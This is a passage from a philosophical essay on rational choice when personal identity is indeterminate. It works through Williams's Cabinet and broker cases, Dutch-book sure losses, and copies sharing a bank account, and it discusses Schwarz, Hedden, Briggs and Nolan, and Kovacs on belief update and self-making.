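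The farmer benefits because his neighbour expects him to keep his word. Alpha's broker makes the same offers whatever he expects Alpha to do, so any benefit to Alpha has to come from how Alpha's own choices fit together, and whether there is one depends on the plan.

Suppose the broker offers the investment and then the loan to three groups of a hundred duplicates of Alpha, who is Omega on half of the sharpenings. The first group chooses at random each time, the second follows Williams's scoreboard, and the third follows a plan to accept both contracts.

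| Group | What they typically do | Total if Alpha is Omega | Total if Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose afresh each time | 25 refuse both, 25 accept both, 25 take only the investment, 25 take only the loan | +250 | +250 |
| Keep to the scoreboard | 50 take only the investment, 50 take only the loan | +250 | +250 |
| Plan to accept both | 100 accept both | +500 | +500 |

The totals treat each duplicate as having the same prospects as Alpha. The scoreboard stops anyone from forgoing a sure gain, but it also stops anyone from getting the safe 5 utils, so the group does no better than the switchers. Consistency improves the average result here only if the plan can include the compromise that Caprice forbids. The benefits of planning are therefore a better argument for something like Petersen's rule, which lets Alpha stick to any plan that wasn't a sure loss at the outset, than for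 Restrictive.

The buyback gives a stronger argument for being resolute. Alpha expects to cancel half the time if he invests, so on the sharpening where he is Omega, investing is worth 52.5 utils to him. If he could hire a lawyer to stop him from cancelling, investing would be worth 100. Caprice therefore permits him to pay the lawyer up to 47.5 utils. But paying is a sure loss, because on either sharpening he would be better off by the whole fee if he invested and kept the contract without a lawyer, and a resolute Alpha gets the same protection without paying.

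Hedden would reply that investing and keeping the contract isn't an option Alpha has when the broker first approaches him. On his view, we choose only what to decide now, and any longer course of action needs the cooperation of our later selves. If Alpha can't count on that cooperation, it may be sensible to pay for a lawyer, just as it would be if somebody else were going to make the second choice. A defender of resolute choice will answer that Alpha can count on it, because nobody else will make that choice and he can decide now to keep the contract. Liberal and Restrictive differ on whether such a decision can bind him later.

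## Can a mind that is modified or copied repeatedly choose coherently?

So far, the broker has made all his offers before Alpha enters the Cabinet. Alpha is definitely the person who invests and then considers the buyback, and it is indeterminate only whether Alpha is the beneficiary. A mind that is modified repeatedly may have to make choices both before and after a modification, and someone else may make half of a copied mind's choices. The numerical cases below are extensions of the broker's offers, not results from the literature, except where they are attributed to a named philosopher.

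### Two changes ahead

Suppose A is about to go through two Cabinets. B comes out of the first and goes into the second, and C comes out of the second. A can't survive as C without first surviving as B, so there are three kinds of sharpening: A survives as both B and C, as B only, or as neither. A can invest for a later person, paying 10 now so that this person receives 25. He can also borrow against a later person, receiving 15 now and leaving that person to repay 25.

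| A's choices | Survives to C | Survives to B only | Survives neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest for C | +15 | −10 | −10 |
| Borrow against B | −10 | −10 | +15 |
| Invest for C and borrow against B | +5 | −20 | +5 |
| Invest for B | +15 | +15 | −10 |
| Borrow against C | −10 | +15 | +15 |
| Invest for B and borrow against C | +5 | +30 | +5 |

Accepting both an investment and a loan guaranteed 5 utils with one Cabinet, but with two, the outcome depends on which later person each contract names. If A invests for C and borrows against B, and then survives only to B, he has paid for an investment that benefits someone else and must also repay the loan himself.

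Accepting both contracts isn't a sure loss, because it gives A 5 on two kinds of sharpening where refusing both would give him nothing. But it isn't his best choice on any sharpening. If A survives to C, he should invest and not borrow. If he survives neither change, he should borrow and not invest, and if he survives to B only, he should do neither. The scoreboard therefore blocks this combination. Once A invests for C, he survives to C on every live sharpening, and there the loan costs him 10. If he borrows first, he must count himself as surviving neither change, and then the investment costs him 10. Without a scoreboard, if A follows Randomize and each kind makes up a third of the sharpenings, he will end up with both contracts one time in nine.

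The scoreboard allows A to invest for B and borrow against C. Investing for B is right whether he survives only to B or all the way to C, so both kinds of sharpening stay live, and borrowing against C is right if he survives only to B. Together, these choices gain him at least 5 utils on every sharpening. When Alpha faced one Cabinet, the scoreboard ruled out a similarly safe combination because it wasn't the best course on any sharpening. A is allowed one only because a second machine might kill him, which makes the ban on compromise look rather arbitrary.

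If surviving a later change requires surviving all the earlier ones, the record for a longer series only has to show how many changes A might survive. Twenty changes then give 21 possibilities, whereas twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions would give about a million.

### Does one verdict settle the next?

Suppose A faces twenty Cabinets, and the broker goes through them all in advance. For the person who will come out of each one, he offers A a contract and then a buyback. If A invests and then cancels, he is sure to lose 5 utils. If he makes each choice independently at even odds, he has a 25 per cent chance of doing this in any given round. Over twenty rounds, his chance of at least one sure loss is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7 per cent. On average he will suffer five such losses, totalling 25 utils.

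A can avoid these losses without a consistent view of all twenty changes. Each loss arises within a single round, so he could keep a scoreboard for that round and then discard it. But discarding it is safe only if the rounds are unrelated.

An admissible line between red and not-red can't separate two patches of exactly the same colour. Similarly, if two changes are alike in every way that matters, it seems that on any given sharpening, A must survive both or neither. This removes the middle column of A's table, where refusing both offers was the best course. Investing for C and borrowing against B would then guarantee him 5 utils, and refusing both would forgo that gain. An A who refuses the investment, discards the record and then refuses the loan has made this mistake. If the broker makes ten such pairs of offers, A has a 94 per cent chance of making the mistake at least once.

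The middle column disappears only if C is at least as similar to A as B is, perhaps because the second Cabinet disturbs only what the first already disturbed. More often the damage will add up, so A may count himself as surviving the first change but not the second.

Choosing consistently can also lead to losses. If all twenty changes really are alike, and A gives up 1 util in the first round so that a later person can have 2, he has committed himself to treating every change as one he survives. He must then accept the other nineteen contracts at 10 utils each, a further loss of 190 utils. Nobody would have expected that loss when giving up the first util.

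Many small modifications are different, because each version of the mind closely resembles its neighbours but the last may be very unlike the first. Williams's model of the colour patches applies directly. Suppose A has 99 later versions, all borderline, and there are 100 equally weighted places where A might end. If the broker offers A an investment for each version in order, A will tend to keep accepting, just as the speaker tends to keep saying "red". Once he refuses to invest for one version, the scoreboard requires him to refuse for all the later ones.

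Without a scoreboard, A might refuse to invest for version 50 and then agree to invest for version 51. Suppose the first contract costs 10, the second costs 11, and each pays 25. Accepting only the second is then worse on every sharpening than accepting only the first, since A can't reach version 51 without reaching version 50. If he chooses afresh each time, the chance that he refuses the first and accepts the second is 0.5 × 0.49, or 24.5 per cent. So a mind that changes gradually is about as exposed to the broker as one that changes drastically once, and the broker has many more chances to exploit it.

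### Choosing after the change

Omega's position differs from Alpha's because riches that arrive after the Cabinet are definitely Omega's, so he has no reason to sell the contract for half of what Alpha paid. Omega's past is unsettled, but a selfish person can't do anything for his past. Most of his choices will therefore be the same whichever way Alpha settled the question. The exceptions arise when Alpha has left him a debt or when another change is coming.

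In the debt case, Alpha borrows 15 utils and leaves Omega to repay 25, which is a good deal for Alpha if he isn't Omega. After the Cabinet, the broker offers to let Omega settle the debt early for 20, and Omega gladly agrees, so the broker makes 5 utils. If Alpha is Omega, one person has received 15 and paid 20, and he would have done better to sign nothing. If Alpha isn't Omega, Alpha got 15 for free and Omega paid 20 to settle someone else's debt.

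Omega is definitely worse off than if there had been no loan, because he is worse off on both sharpenings. But a sure loss is a course of action, and it is indeterminate whether Omega's course of action included taking the loan. So there is no fact of the matter about whether he has himself to blame. Inheriting a scoreboard wouldn't have helped him, because settling early was the right choice on every sharpening.

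Inheritance matters more when B must make a choice after the first change but before the second. Suppose the broker offers A the investment for C before the first change, and offers B the loan against C after it. Whether B survives as C is now a separate question, so there are four kinds of sharpening.

| | A, B and C are one person | Only A and B are the same | Only B and C are the same | All three are different |
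|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A of investing for C | +15 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Value to B of borrowing against C | −10 | +15 | −10 | +15 |

If A and B both refuse, they together miss a gain of 5, and if A is B, one person has missed it. But A's scoreboard doesn't require B to accept the loan, even if B inherits the entire scoreboard. A's refusal rules out only the first column, and B may still refuse on the basis of the third, where he is C but was never A.

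The result changes if A also invested for B. That choice rules out the third and fourth columns, and A's refusal to invest for C rules out the first. Only the second column remains, so B has to take the loan. B therefore has to coordinate with A only when, on the record of past choices, B already counts as A.

This helps with the idea that B should inherit the scoreboard if and only if he is A. That rule alone doesn't tell B what to do, because it is indeterminate whether he is A. Hedden raised the same difficulty about updating beliefs after teletransportation. But B can choose without first settling whether he is A. He can carry forward all the live sharpenings, including those on which A's choices were someone else's, and act on any one of them.

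B may also inherit the scoreboard through memory, whoever B is. Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, treats beliefs this way. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body, and he is recreated on two moons. Schwarz holds that what Fred's two successors should believe when they wake doesn't depend on whether either of them is Fred. Someone designing intelligent amoebae that regularly divide would have to decide how their beliefs should carry over to make the best use of information already gathered, but wouldn't need a theory of amoeba identity to do so.

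Schwarz's rule for updating has two steps. You first move your confidence in each possible situation to the situation that would come next, and then adjust for what you have just learned. In the simplest case, where every situation has exactly one successor,

P₂(X) = P₁(next X | next E)

where P₁ and P₂ are the old and new credences, E is the new evidence, and "next X" is the claim that X will be true at the following moment. Nothing in the rule requires the believer to be the same person throughout.

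Passing on a scoreboard is harder to justify than passing on beliefs. Fred's beliefs are worth keeping because they contain information about the world, which is as useful to his successors as it was to him. Alpha's scoreboard contains only the results of arbitrary choices. It helps later choices fit with earlier ones, and a successor has a selfish reason to want that only if he shares in the outcomes of both. The amoeba designer should pass the scoreboard on if the amoebae live off a common store of food, but could leave it out if each generation eats only what it finds for itself.

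The change might also erase the record. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) considers how people should compensate for their tendency to lose information, and holds that fallback norms apply when someone can't meet the ideal ones. A could write the record down and leave it where B will find it. If he can't, he could adopt a policy simple enough to need no record, such as always siding with survival, but this is one of the fixed policies that Williams rejects. If A expects to forget and has nowhere to write, he may have to choose between being inconstant and being safe from the broker.

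A long-lived mind can make a series of choices that is bad by its own standards even when nothing is indeterminate. Williams discusses David Lewis's example of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years but can remember only 150 years back and plan only 150 years ahead. Suppose Methuselah cares only about the parts of his life to which he is connected in this way. At 300, he does not care about being 500, so he accepts 1 util in exchange for losing 100 at that age. At 400, he does care about being 500, and he gives up 50 utils to cancel the loss. The 300-year-old cares about the 400-year-old, so by his own standards the two deals together leave him 49 utils worse off.

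Foresight is enough to protect Methuselah because his concerns shift predictably over the centuries. At 300, he can predict that he will cancel the debt a century later, so he should turn down the util. Alpha couldn't protect himself by looking ahead because he expected to choose at random.

### Copies that share an account

Suppose a machine has copied someone, and the two copies, Left and Right, share a bank account. Next week both will enter Cabinets with identical settings, and the people who come out will take over the account. The copies and the changes are exactly alike, so assume that every sharpening counts either both copies as surviving or neither. The broker offers Left the investment and Right the loan, with all payments made to or from the account.

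If Left and Right each follow Randomize at even odds, both will refuse a quarter of the time, and the account will then miss 5 utils that it could have gained on every sharpening. Missing a sure gain is much more likely with more copies. Suppose ten copies share an account, and the broker offers the investment to five of them and the loan to the other five. The group misses a sure gain if at least one copy refuses an investment and at least one refuses a loan, because accepting that pair would have added 5 utils. The chance is (31/32)², or about 94 per cent.

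It isn't obvious that anyone has been irrational. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, points out that it is irrational for one agent to hold two contradictory beliefs, but not for two agents to hold one each, and that it can be unclear how many agents there are. He proposes that there are vastly more agents than we usually think, and that our purposes determine which of them are worth evaluating. On this view, Left and Right could each be an agent and also make up a third agent together. Right's refusal is irrelevant to whether Left reasoned well, but a bank deciding whether to lend against the account should be more interested in the pair.

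If Left and Right choose in turn, a shared scoreboard solves the problem. When Left refuses the investment, Left strikes out the sharpenings on which Left survives, and Right must then take the loan. If they choose at the same time in separate rooms, they need a sharpening that was picked beforehand. The original could have drawn one at random before the copying, so that both copies remember it.

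Williams holds that using a coin doesn't rule out any sharpenings, so the copies would also need to treat the result as settling the question. Even then, they do no better on average than if they choose separately, as was true of the duplicates who kept to the scoreboard. If the original can leave instructions, the best instruction is to accept both contracts for a certain 5 utils. Caprice forbids it, which seems a serious problem for a rule meant to guide a group that pools its payoffs.

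Erasing someone's memory between choices creates much the same difficulty as copying them. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time* describes Beauty's memory loss as potential "epistemic fission". If the coin lands tails, how she updates her beliefs between Sunday and Monday also determines what she will believe on Tuesday, so her state of mind on Sunday has two successors. A policy she adopts on Sunday can likewise coordinate what she does on both days.

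A copied mind can also be exploited through its beliefs. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident that a machine will copy you tonight and put one copy in a red room and the other in a blue room. If it doesn't, you will wake in one of the two rooms, with equal chances. When you wake in the red room, you might reason that all you have learned about the world is that somebody woke in a red room. This rules out only the possibility that you weren't copied and woke in the blue room, so your confidence that there are two of you rises to 2/3. It would have risen just as much in the blue room.

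Schwarz gives an example with this structure, using the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a measurement splits the observer. Beforehand, you would consider it fair to win $3 if there is no split and lose $3 if there is one. Afterwards, whatever you see, you would consider it fair to win $2 if there was a split and lose $4 if there wasn't. If you take both bets, you lose $1 either way. Schwarz answers that you should also take into account that *you* are the one in the red room, which counts against some of the possibilities with copying as well.

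The loss depends on each copy bearing the first bet in full. If the copies share an account, then after a split the account loses $3 once and wins $2 twice, so the bookmaker loses $1. He therefore needs to know how many accounts there are before he can tell whether the bets form a Dutch book.

### Caring about both successors

Before a split, the original has to decide how much to care about each successor. Williams describes Scotty, who steps into a teletransporter that malfunctions and produces two copies of him. On David Lewis's 1976 account, a person is a series of momentary stages that is as large as possible while every stage is psychologically connected to every other. So there were two people all along, Scotty1 and Scotty2, who shared every stage before the accident. Williams says that when Scotty wonders before the accident who he is, it is indeterminate whether "I" refers to Scotty1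 or Scotty2.

Suppose a contract takes 10 utils from Scotty now and gives Scotty1 15 after the accident. Parfit would tell Scotty to accept, because Scotty is fully connected to Scotty1. If Scotty instead weighted the benefit by the share of sharpenings on which he is Scotty1, it would be worth only 7.5 utils, so he should refuse. Under Caprice, he may accept or refuse.

Williams asks what it would take for someone who cares about identity to follow Parfit's advice. In the Cabinet, where the connection between Alpha and Omega is partial, Alpha's confidence that he is Omega has to match the degree to which this is true. That doesn't work for Scotty, who must instead treat a claim as true if it is true on at least one sharpening. He then fully believes that he is Scotty1 and fully believes that he is Scotty2, but doesn't believe that he is both. Williams accepts this result and concludes that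 different kinds of indeterminacy call for different attitudes. If so, a mind that is sometimes modified and sometimes copied shouldn't expect one rule to cover both cases.

The disagreement affects what counts as a loss. Suppose the broker also offers a contract that costs 10 and gives Scotty2 15.

| Scotty's choice | Scotty is Scotty1 | Scotty is Scotty2 |
|---|---|---|
| First contract only | +5 | −10 |
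| Second contract only | −10 | +5 |
| Both contracts | −5 | −5 |

Caprice permits Scotty to accept each contract when he considers it on its own, but accepting both is a sure loss. If he cares fully about both successors, however, he pays 20 and gains 30, so accepting both gives him a net gain of 10. We can't say that the broker exploits Scotty until we know which way of adding up his interests is right.

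Briggs and Nolan describe a similar problem in ethics in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*. They imagine six people dividing a pie, one of whom will split into a hundred people next week. If those hundred people already exist and overlap until the split, it seems that they should get the whole pie. The other five people would lose 160 units of enjoyment between them, but each of the hundred would gain 31, for a total of 3,100. Briggs and Nolan find this absurd, and suggest that welfare maximisers could add up the welfare of person-stages instead of persons.

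They are concerned with what we owe to everyone, not with selfish choice, but the two ways of counting also lead to opposite conclusions about Scotty's contracts. If we count persons, the total is −10, because Scotty1 and Scotty2 each pay 20 and receive 15. If we count stages, the total is +10, because the early stages pay 20 once and the later ones receive 30 between them.

Counting stages fits Parfit's advice better, but it raises a problem for a mind facing a long series of changes. Briggs and Nolan report an objection from Michael Slote and David Velleman, who think that a life that starts badly and improves can be better than one that starts well and declines, even if the stages are equally good overall. Someone who simply added up stages would be indifferent between a series of changes that made them steadily happier and the same series in reverse.

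### Can a mind decide who it is?

A mind might hope to avoid these problems by deciding for itself what it survives. In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs defends a view on which this is partly possible. He assumes that many overlapping objects are located where you are, including one that ends when you enter a teletransporter and one that continues in the person who steps out. These objects begin and end when they do regardless of what anyone thinks, but your beliefs about yourself help determine which of them you refer to as "I". Roughly, you are the one that best fits those beliefs, provided the fit isn't an accident due to misleading evidence or a bad response to evidence.

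You will survive teletransportation if you enter the teletransporter expecting to travel, and die if you enter expecting to die. After fission, too, there is usually a fact about which successor is you. Suppose a medical student splits in two, and one successor qualifies as a doctor while the other drops out to become an artist. If the student seriously planned to be a doctor, the student is, other things being equal, the successor who becomes one. It is indeterminate which successor is the student only if both fit the student's beliefs equally well.

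This would help Williams's mind-making view, which allows Alpha and a duplicate to form opposite beliefs about survival. On Kovacs's view, both could be right, because each belief would help determine whom it is about. But one investment may not be enough to do this, because whom a belief is about depends on how well a candidate fits everything Alpha believes about himself.

It would not protect Alpha from the broker. Kovacs allows the reference of "I" to change when the speaker's beliefs change. If you enter the teletransporter sure that you will die, and the person who steps out is sure that she entered it, you are both right. You were referring to Perisher, who stops existing in the machine, and she is referring to Survivor, who continues to exist afterward.

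Suppose Alpha invests while he thinks of himself as Survivor, then accepts the buyback while he thinks of himself as Perisher. Each choice is best for the person he has in mind when he makes it. But Survivor and Perisher share all of Alpha's life before the Cabinet, including the wasted money. On Kovacs's view, which removes the indeterminacy, there are definitely two people, and both have lost 5 utils.

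Omega might try to use the view to escape Alpha's debts by thinking of himself as a new person. Kovacs describes a criminal who sincerely comes to believe that he never committed his crime. If he still hides from the police and feels he owes the victims something, most of his beliefs fit the person who committed it, so he is that person. He would be somebody else only if he disowned his past so completely that he might report the crime as a witness. An Omega who disowned Alpha's debts but kept Alpha's savings would probably not count as a new person.

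Kovacs leaves open what the view implies for self-interest, and takes seriously a problem that Eric Olson raises about "subpeople". If other thinkers overlap with you, some of them may exist only while you are doing a boring task, and they will never enjoy the reward. Perisher is in this position when Alpha invests, because Perisher loses the 10 utils and ceases to exist before the riches arrive. If Perisher's interests count, then Alpha can't invest without making someone else bear the loss. The same would be true of anyone who saves for retirement, with or without a Cabinet.
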